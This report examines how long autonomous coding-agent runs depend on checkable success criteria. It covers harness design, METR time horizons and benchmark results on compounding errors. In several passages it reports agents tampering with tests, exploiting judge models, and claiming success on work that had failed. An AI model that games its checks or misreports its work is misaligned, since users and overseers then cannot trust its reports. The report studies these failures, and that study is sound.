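# Checkable success criteria and the limits of long autonomous coding runs

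## How a coding agent is kept running for hours or days

A coding agent is a program that does software work on its own. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the code and continues based on the results. It combines a large language model, which generates text a fragment at a time, with ordinary software called the harness. The harness gives the model its tools, stores its notes, restarts it and controls when it stops. Two widely used coding agents are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or a function while a programmer watched. Agents now work unattended for hours or days, in one case for 19 days.

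People disagree about what limits the useful length of a long coding run. Some engineers who set up these runs think it depends less on the model than on having a way to tell correct work from incorrect work.

### One cycle of the loop

A language model can only produce text, so the harness has to turn that text into actions. Suppose a user asks for a like button on a web page, an example from the Claude Code team that appears in *Practical Loop Engineering* by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026). The harness sends the model this request along with a description of the available tools. The model first outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the conversation. The model then outputs an edit, which the harness writes to disk, followed by a command to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and adds the results to the conversation, such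 as two failures with their line numbers.

If the model produces another edit, the harness applies it and the tests run again. The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, and the user gets back what the Claude Code team calls "something it believes works". The user then tries the button and writes the next prompt.

### Why a session ends, and how a harness restarts it

Every file, edit and test log in this exchange takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. A large project fills it quickly. In an engineering post on long application-building runs, Anthropic describes models losing coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills. Some models also start wrapping up work early as they near the limit, which the company calls "context anxiety".

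A session can also end for more ordinary reasons before the work is complete. The model may ask a question while the user is away. *Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents* (Saravia, 2026) adds turn limits and cases where the model settles for a partial solution.

The crudest way to keep an agent running is a script that restarts it whenever it stops. Programmers call this the Ralph loop, and Osmani attributes it to Geoff Huntley. The script gives the agent the same instructions each time. Each new session has no memory of the last one, and can continue from the half-built program only because the project's files stay on disk. Osmani and others tried the method mostly on personal projects, where getting stuck did little harm.

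Half-built code is a poor record of what an earlier session tried or what remains to be done, so harness builders added progress files. In an early Anthropic harness, a first agent split the product description into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session.

There are two ways to make room when the context window fills. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. A context reset discards the whole conversation and starts a new agent with only the handoff notes. Compaction preserves continuity, but the agent may still wrap up its work too early. A reset fixes that if the notes contain enough for the next agent to continue the work. However, it uses more tokens (the text fragments that models read and write), takes longer and needs a more complicated harness.

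Which of the two works better depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped work early so often that Anthropic found compaction insufficient and built its harness around resets. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the company dropped resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also removed the rule that split the work into one-feature sprints. Anthropic argues in the post that builders add each part of a harness because they assume the model needs help with something, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

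### Stop conditions

A script that only restarts an agent will keep doing so long after the work is finished, which is the opposite problem to a model that quits early. The script needs a success criterion, which states what must be true for the work to count as done, and a check, which is anything that accepts or rejects the finished work.

Claude Code combines both in its /goal command. The user writes a condition and a limit, such as a home page score of 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, and a maximum of five tries. Each time the agent is about to stop, a second model checks what has happened against the condition and sends the agent back to work, until the condition is met or the tries run out. Osmani gives a stricter version for speeding up a dashboard. It sets a target score and loading time, forbids changes to certain interfaces that other code relies on, and stops the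 run after two turns without improvement or ten turns in total. Saravia likens such a goal to a contract that sets out the end state, the evidence for it, the constraints and, where possible, the budget.

According to Osmani, the second model in /goal reads only the transcript and checks whether the user's hard rules have been met, not whether the work is good. A page that scores 92 but looks dreadful would satisfy the condition. To judge quality, Osmani uses a separate agent that did not write the code.

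A related command, /loop, reruns a prompt at fixed intervals, which suits recurring chores such as checking new bug reports every hour. These loops expire after seven days. Osmani suggests that the usual sign of a stalled loop is an agent repeating the same command with the same result, and that it is probably time to stop after the third time. A harness without such a rule could keep that agent running for a week, so the length of a run does not show how much it achieved.

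### Three meanings of "long"

A run may be called long because it takes hours. Clock time is easy to report but hard to compare, because it depends on how fast the provider's computers serve the model and how long the agent waits for other programs. In Anthropic's experiments with web page design, full runs took up to four hours, partly because a judging agent had to click through the live page in every round.

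Other reports count tokens or the number of steps the agent took. After early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent.Space reported that a single agent thread stayed coherent over billions of tokens (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A thread that long presumably exceeds the model's context window many times over, so the figure reflects the harness as well as the model. It also measures effort rather than accomplishment, since an agent repeating a useless command still uses tokens.

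The remaining sense is the time a skilled person would need for the same task. It describes the task rather than the agent's run, and the best-known measurements in the field use it.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-control test. The model then makes six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its standard form the curve is

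P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) the model's chance of success and β a measure of how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon lies where (t/h)^β equals one quarter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only four.

The curve doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

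According to METR, the horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in well under two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than someone who knows the code. METR chose self-contained, well-specified tasks with success criteria that a program can score, so its main series of measurements describes work that can be checked automatically.

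Those estimates rose steeply during 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which had guessed human times, and to the best models being able to do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

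Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review coverage. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By Cotra's account, it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The one-week figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

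The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

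Horizons from everyday work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the two companies. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam estimated these longer horizons from a general capability score and METR did not measure them, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. OpenAI also reports a gap in the same direction, though people disagree about how to interpret it.

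### The argument from checks

Saravia puts the engineers' view most plainly when he writes that "autonomy only works when the system has a reliable verifier" (this report calls a verifier a check). Osmani likewise hands tasks over fully only when the stopping conditions are clear. This view becomes a five-step argument when it is spelled out and extended to work outside programming.

1. Agents make some mistakes at every stage of a long task.
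2. Without a reliable signal that something is wrong, they build further work on those mistakes.
3. So the quality of the available check sets the useful length of an unsupervised run.
4. Much knowledge work has no such check.
5. So the use of agents in that work will grow more slowly than the ability of the models.

"Useful length" in the third step means how much work, measured in human time, an agent gets right before a person has to look at it. It does not include running time or tokens used. The reliable signal in the second step would normally come from an external check that the agent neither wrote nor controls, but the wording leaves open whether an agent's judgement of its own work could ever be enough. The fifth step compares two rates of growth, so it would still be true if agents spread quickly through law offices and newsrooms, as long as the models improved even faster.

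## What makes a success criterion checkable

A success criterion is checkable when there is a check that returns a result for any work the agent submits, can be run as often as the agent needs, and is rarely wrong. Each of these is a matter of degree and depends on the available tools as well as the task. A criterion that nobody could check last year may become checkable once somebody writes a good test suite.

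A check can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, it accepts faulty work, so the run stops and the user receives that work marked as done. In a false alarm, it rejects correct work, so the agent keeps changing something that was already finished, which wastes time and may spoil it.

How far a user can trust an acceptance depends on the agent as well as the check. Let p be the share of the agent's attempts that are right, f the chance that the check accepts a wrong attempt and a the chance that it rejects a right one. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

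(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − a)]

Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the agent is right half the time, 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, but if it is right only one time in ten, 32% are wrong. A harness that makes the agent retry until a solution passes will usually end with a pass, so a test suite that works well on easy tasks can be misleading on hard ones.

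What counts as wrong depends on the user's purpose, which a written criterion may not capture. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents writing security software and using a prover to check it. A prover is a program that tries to show that code meets its specification for every possible input. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields while deriving the encryption keys. The specification did not state the order of the fields, so the prover correctly accepted the code, but this was a false pass for anyone who wanted a working connection. The fault appeared when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

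### Three properties that resemble checkability

A task is well specified if its goal leaves no doubt about what is wanted. "Name the company whose shares will rise most over the next ten years" is well specified, but checking the answer takes ten years. A task can also be checkable without being well specified. A firm that wants to replace an old, undocumented program has no specification to give the agent, but it can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy uses the same distinction to separate an era when hand-written programs automated what people could specify from one in which trained neural networks automate what people can verify.

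An easy task can be hard to check. The discussion under John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* includes an example. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but a person who receives only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the primes. Factoring, by contrast, is very hard to do but trivial to check by multiplication. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that internet security depends on this asymmetry.

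The third property is that developers can train models on the task with automatic rewards, meaning software scores each attempt and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Kim explains in *Rethinking Verifiability* why a task can have this property without being checkable during a run. Developers who train a model on competition mathematics have the answers, so they can score every attempt. When the model is later given a new problem, there is no answer key, and checking its solution may be almost as hard as finding it. Conversely, Alperen Keles, a blogger on software verification, argues that perfect checkability doesn't help a model learn to factor large numbers, because checking a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is.

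### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement about checkable tasks concerns training. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict takes a few seconds.
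3. Scalable checking: many solutions can go through at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded scores: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei cites as evidence that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that models have solved most benchmarks. The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Keles offers factoring as a counterexample, but factoring lacks Wei's fifth property and may be impossible to solve efficiently, so Wei and Keles disagree less than they seem to.

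In training, a model makes an enormous number of attempts at many problems and changes a little each time. An agent at work makes a few attempts at one problem, so it needs different things from a check. Universal agreement matters less; if a shop owner wants a green button, the owner's verdict is enough. The check's speed matters in proportion to the length of the run. A full run of Philipp's prover takes hours, and the agents still completed every module the project attempted. Checking many solutions at once helps only when several attempts run in parallel.

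Low noise matters at least as much as in training, because a single false pass can end the run. Graded scores matter too. Wei notes that developers can get a continuous score by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, but an agent with one task has nothing to average, so the check has to show where the work falls short. Philipp's prover identifies the statement it couldn't prove and often supplies an input that breaks the code. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that solvers which return only pass or fail give an AI no way to guide its search. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs.

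Philipp's project abandoned its agent's attempt to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Proof-checking software could presumably have verified a finished proof, but no check could measure progress towards one.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software and prove it correct, counts only complete solutions because easy requirements can inflate a partial score. A partial score can still guide an agent during a run, but a harness that stops the run at 95% may leave the hard requirements unmet.

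Wei's list leaves out two conditions that matter during a run. The check has to be available while the agent works, unlike the answer key in Kim's example. It also helps if the agent can undo a failed attempt. Karpathy lists this among the requirements for training and calls such an environment "resettable". An agent can usually undo a change to code by restoring an earlier version of the file, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.

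### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, sorts checks by three qualities. Scalability is whether the check can be run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict still holds for unusual work, and for work by a model that is learning to get its work accepted by exploiting weaknesses in the check instead of doing the task.

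The team claims that most checks have only two of these qualities. Unit tests, small programs that each test one piece of code, are cheap to run and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge is also cheap to run and can assess more of what the user wants, but a stronger model learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers are robust and faithful to what the user wants, but there are too few of them.

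This sorting is rough. The team caught models tampering with tests and looking up published fixes, so unit tests are only relatively robust. Scalability also matters less for one run than for training, because a person can't review a million training attempts but could judge three versions of a web page if the agent can wait for the answer.

### Six tasks

A sudoku meets every condition in the definition. A short program can confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits from one to nine. Even this check must be written carefully, because a program that doesn't also compare the grid with the printed clues would accept the solution to a different puzzle.

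Writing a compiler is far harder than solving a sudoku, but an existing compiler for the same language makes the result almost as easy to check. The agent compiles a program with both compilers, runs the two results and compares what they print. The existing compiler serves as a reference program, which means the agent treats its output as correct. The comparison covers only the programs tested, and it doesn't measure whether the new compiler's own code is readable. It can also raise false alarms, because C leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined and two correct compilers may give different results for them.

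An agent cloning a website can likewise check its work against the original, but it can see only part of that site. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works properly. That is true of the buttons and pages, but not of how the site stores passwords or whether it could handle millions of visitors. Screenshots cover even less because, as *The Verification Horizon* points out, each one captures a single state of a page and misses, for example, a menu that opens on a click.

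"Improve the checkout flow" has no success criterion until somebody decides what counts as an improvement. A shop might choose the share of customers who complete a purchase after starting the checkout. If that share is 50%, detecting a rise to 51% by the usual statistical standards requires about 40,000 customers for each version. That could take weeks, so the agent would get very few attempts. The agent could also raise the share by hiding the delivery charge, which the owner presumably wouldn't want. The shop could instead require that the checkout have at most three screens and still pass all existing payment tests. An agent can check that in minutes, but the owner has to judge in advance whether fewer screens are better.

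Wei notes that an essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. Each claim may be easy to look up, but there are many, and missing a single error means passing an essay that should fail. Requiring the writer to give a source for every claim would shorten the work, but it wouldn't show whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

Wei's example of a scientific hypothesis is that eating only bison and broccoli benefits the general population. This takes one sentence to propose but would take years to test. The criterion is objective and a good trial might rarely be wrong, so only time and cost make the hypothesis hard to check. An agent that works for a few days could not check it, but could still test parts of the work, such as the code that analyses the trial data.

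### Who pays for the check

Preparation done before the agent starts is often what makes a task checkable. With an answer key, marking a competition problem takes seconds. A test suite with good coverage makes checking a programming exercise just as quick, and Wei gives the practice site LeetCode as an example. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps less with marking "Name a Dutch soccer player". It speeds up the work, but somebody still has to look up the names that aren't on it.

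The author of a programming exercise has to write its tests. The compiler could be checked against a reference program that other programmers had written years earlier. The Qwen Team also draws on earlier work when it builds training tasks from published code changes that came with tests. It accepts a set of tests only if the old code fails them and the corrected code passes. This removes tests that accept or reject everything. The remaining tests may still not match the instructions, and the team found some that tested functions not mentioned in the task description.

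Formal proof used to take more work than any other kind of preparation. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says proved software is rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand, and has a general coding agent write them instead. For an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about six weeks of work by a junior developer with roughly six hours spent supervising agents, a ratio of about 40, or 20 after counting review and the preparation of instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

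Even when proofs become easier to produce, somebody still has to decide what to prove. De Moura describes a shortcut in which the user and the AI write a slow program so simple that it is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. Philipp turned a vaguer requirement into a test. Encryption code can leak a secret key if it runs slightly longer for some keys than for others, so the project added timing tools that fail any code with such differences.

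Neither method determines whose idea of correctness the check enforces. De Moura observes that the specification of a voting system or a medical device encodes values as well as logic, and Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. Whoever requests the work therefore has to supply some judgement, however easy the rest becomes.

An agent can write its own tests so that the user doesn't have to. Kim suggests that agents do this when they have only written instructions, and that they split a large problem into parts they can test more strictly. But Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into each. Because the agent is checking its own work, someone still has to provide an external check.

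### Is checking easier than producing?

In the LessWrong post, Wentworth argues that people's intuition that checking is much easier than producing comes from a biased sample. People who think about P and NP usually have in mind problems in NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are quick to check, so Wentworth is not very impressed that checking is easier than producing for these problems. If checking were always much easier, an unreliable agent would be acceptable for almost any work, because people could easily throw out its failures.

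The post offers a counterexample. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since an empty one will do, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

One commenter replied that people don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one too convoluted to judge can ask for a clearer one. The commenter also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it.

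The reply was that reviewers find their work easy only because nobody expects them to catch every problem. Checking is hard when the work must hold up for every possible input, particularly if someone is trying to hide a flaw. The commenter conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument for having one model point out potential bugs in another's code. Another reader of the post objected that confirming reported flaws never shows that none remain.

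In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the view that checking is generally easy. Wentworth infers that, if this view is right, people can delegate work in a very general sense, but he doubts the premise.

A further reply noted that part of the dispute comes from using "verification" for two jobs. One is deciding whether a program computes a given function, which no procedure can do for every program. The other is checking whether a text is a valid proof that it does, which is easy. Work that arrives with its own evidence is therefore much easier to check, which is why supplying the two primes makes such a difference. "Send it back" works when the reviewer can see that the evidence is missing, but it does not protect against work that looks clear and is wrong.

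The Qwen Team believes that for coding agents, reliable checking used to be easier than producing a plausible solution but is now harder. This is partly because writing a candidate program now takes very little effort, while checking one is no harder than before. Agents also take on larger projects, whose short descriptions leave most details open and which may need hundreds of tests. The claim seems right for such projects but wrong for a sudoku or a compiler with a reference program. The argument about long runs doesn't require settling which is harder in general, because it depends on whether the particular task has an accurate check that takes little effort.

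### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem to support its view that a perfect check is unrealistic. The theorem concerns what programs do when they run, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour.

The proof shows that any such procedure could also solve the problem in Wentworth's example. Suppose a tool could tell, for every program, whether it computes the square of its input. For any program A and any input to it, we could write a new program that first runs A on that input and then squares the user's number. The new program computes squares only if A stops, so we could use the tool to determine whether A stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

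Rice's theorem places much weaker limits on what can be proved about any one program. A tool can stay within those limits by sometimes answering "unknown", and tools that do this have proved that industrial software such as Windows device drivers will not run forever. A checker can also require the programmer to supply a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a small trusted program can then confirm that every step follows from the rules of logic, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. The Qwen Team's better argument is that users can't fully state what they want, which would be a problem even if Rice's theorem were false.

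De Moura gives an example of a good check. Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original, at every compression level. The ordinary tests were still necessary because this theorem would also hold for two programs that copy their input unchanged.

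*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a researcher later set another agent to attack the proved library. In more than 105 million test executions, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. However, it found that the part for reading archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, could crash by trying to allocate too much memory. It also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes to be correct. A specially made 156-byte file could trigger either fault.

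## Why unchecked mistakes end long runs

People make mistakes too, and they still finish long projects. Problems start when nobody notices an agent's mistake and the agent keeps building on it. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly even rare mistakes add up.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The agent then completes the whole task correctly with probability q^n. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time, and 100 steps only 0.6% of the time.

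Now suppose that a check follows every step. It catches a share s of the wrong steps and wrongly rejects a share a of the right ones, and the agent redoes each rejected step until the check accepts it. An accepted step is then right with probability

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

This is the earlier formula for accepted work, now giving the share that is right instead of the share that is wrong. With q = 0.95 and a = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

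| Wrong steps caught | Chance that 20 steps are all right | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | 0.6% | about 13 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | about 125 |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | about 1,250 |

If an agent catches 99% of its errors instead of 90%, it misses a tenth as many, so it can work about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

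Making the agent more accurate helps just as much as adding a check. An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right completes 100 steps 61% of the time with no check, slightly more often than a 95% agent with a check that catches nine mistakes in ten. The formula therefore shows that the effects of checks and ability multiply, not that checks matter more.

False alarms do less damage than missed errors. When the check rejects 5% of correct steps (a = 0.05), the agent needs about 1.1 attempts per accepted step. If the check rejected half of them, the agent would need about two, and its chance of completing 100 steps with the 90% check would fall from 58% to 35%, because each needless retry could produce a wrong step that the check misses.

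The formula makes assumptions that may not hold in real work. It assumes that steps are independent, so a mistake in one has no effect on the next, and that every missed mistake is permanent. It also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, although an agent that has misread the instructions may well misread them again.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents in a setting close to this model. They used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains with 20 requests each. Each request matches a change that the project's developers made, along with the tests they added for it. A language model wrote the instructions from those tests, and models from three companies had to agree that the instructions told an engineer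 everything necessary. The tests are held out, so the agent never sees them.

A typical request comes with about 500 words of instructions, and the developers changed about 70 lines of code to complete it. The agent works on the project until it considers the request done, then submits. A separate program runs the held-out tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. The next request arrives in a new conversation, with the project as the agent left it, including anything broken.

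Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with a project that passed every test. In 39% of chains, the agent also got every request right on submission and never broke anything that already worked.

| Model | Chains completed | Completed without a slip | Model calls per chain (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
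| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 216 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 401 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 182 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 292 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 560 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 739 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 299 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 388 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 367 |

The 39% is close to the 36% that the formula gives for 20 unchecked steps at 95%. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta measured how often error-free chains picked up their first mistake, then calculated what share of chains would survive 20 requests if that rate stayed constant. For Opus 5.5, the calculation gives 56.8%, and 55.7% of chains survived in the first round of attempts. For Opus 4.8, the figures are 28.7% and 27.5%. The calculated and actual figures differ by no more than 2.9 points for any model.

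This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate comes from the same runs it predicts. It mainly shows that the risk stays roughly constant from request to request. For all ten models, a first mistake was at least as likely per request in the last five requests as in the first five, so agents don't become safer as they go.

Other results contradict the assumption that mistakes are independent. In the first round, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and completed the same 46 others. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, we would expect fewer than one chain in either group. Some requests are hard for every model, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the formula implies.

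The gap between 39% and 51% comes from chains in which something broke but worked again by the end. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in the first round passed again later.

### What a mistake does to later work

A silent miss is wrong work that the agent reports as done and that nothing flags. Chains may also fail because agents write untidy code that becomes harder to extend. To separate the two causes, Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the same requests on two versions of a project, one built by the developers and one built by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until it passed. Success on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged one point lower. Untidy code therefore explains very little of the failure, at least in these small projects and over the 14 or so earlier requests that the comparison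 covers.

Across five models, one silent mistake in the earlier work raised the failure rate of the next request by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 4% to 29%. These figures include only the new request's tests, so they exclude failures inherited from the earlier work.

Part of the increase arises because hard requests tend to come together. As a control, three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on their own broken code. The smallest difference, for Fable 5, could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. The simple formula is too optimistic here because it leaves out that one mistake makes the next more likely.

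The most common first mistake was breaking something that already worked. In one chain, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, each of which would turn the function into a command. Request 9 asked for a way to stack them on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators had first appeared in the latest change, which was its own work, and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them so that they did nothing when used alone. The 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed and the agent reported success, but two held-out tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

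That change would have passed a check limited to the new feature. In 38.5% of first failures, everything requested worked and only earlier behaviour broke. A useful check on a long run therefore has to retest all the earlier work after every step.

### Whether agents can find their own mistakes

Agents need an external check because they don't reliably notice such mistakes themselves. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but work that had just passed the agent's own tests still failed the held-out tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

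Running tests may still be useful. The agents tested nearly everything, so there is hardly any untested work for comparison, and the figures leave out mistakes that the agents found and fixed before submitting. But the figures do show that a passing run adds almost no information about whether the finished work is right. The agents carry their misunderstandings over into the tests, the problem that Philipp described. They also sometimes ignored a warning. In a sample of 300 silent misses from earlier runs, at least 43 followed a test run in which the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading.

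Tests that a model writes from the instructions alone have the opposite problem. When four models wrote such test suites, between 44% and 70% of the suites rejected the developers' correct code. An agent that tried to pass these tests would spend much of its time changing code that was already correct.

Having a second model review the finished work instead was barely more accurate than guessing when Cuadron and Gupta tested it. They gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work, half wrong and half right, without naming the author. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right work.

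By this formula, adding a reviewer would help little. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected 23% of wrong work and 8% of right work. Added to an agent that is right 95% of the time, it would raise the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 42%. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of wrong work and 58% of right work. Because these rates are nearly the same, it would raise the chance only to 37% and would mostly create extra work.

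The OpenAI models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong work but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong work, even without being told which model wrote it.

These reviewers had a difficult job because whoever wrote the code had already removed the mistakes they could find. Some of the work that failed the held-out tests may also have been acceptable, because the tests themselves have faults. The experiment doesn't establish how well an evaluator agent would do if it operated the running program as a user would.

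*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge records of an agent's actions. The data included 9,876 runs of simulated customer service and 1,879 runs in AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. In most of the customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs that had failed. The figure was 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer also operates the phone, perhaps because the customer could report that it still didn't work.

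Advani then tried five judging models with five kinds of prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at spotting false claims of success in customer service, or above 0.54 in AppWorld. The judging models relied on surface signs such as a confident closing message. Simple programs that counted words scored 0.83 and 0.95 respectively, so the records evidently contained clues that the models missed. However, such a program has to be trained on each kind of task first.

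*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building a social app for live music with a coding agent. Despite the automatic checks Meiklejohn had added, the agent would declare each new feature done, and Meiklejohn would then click through the app and find the part that didn't work.

### What one outside message recovered

A person who uses a program can often tell that it is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it helps an agent to be told only that its work is wrong. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and gave it one chance to repair the work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

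The gains varied widely. GLM-5.3 improved by 22 points, from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained one point. Seven of the ten improvements were too large to put down to chance. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some stage. The agent started each repair in a new conversation, so it had to work out again how the code fitted together.

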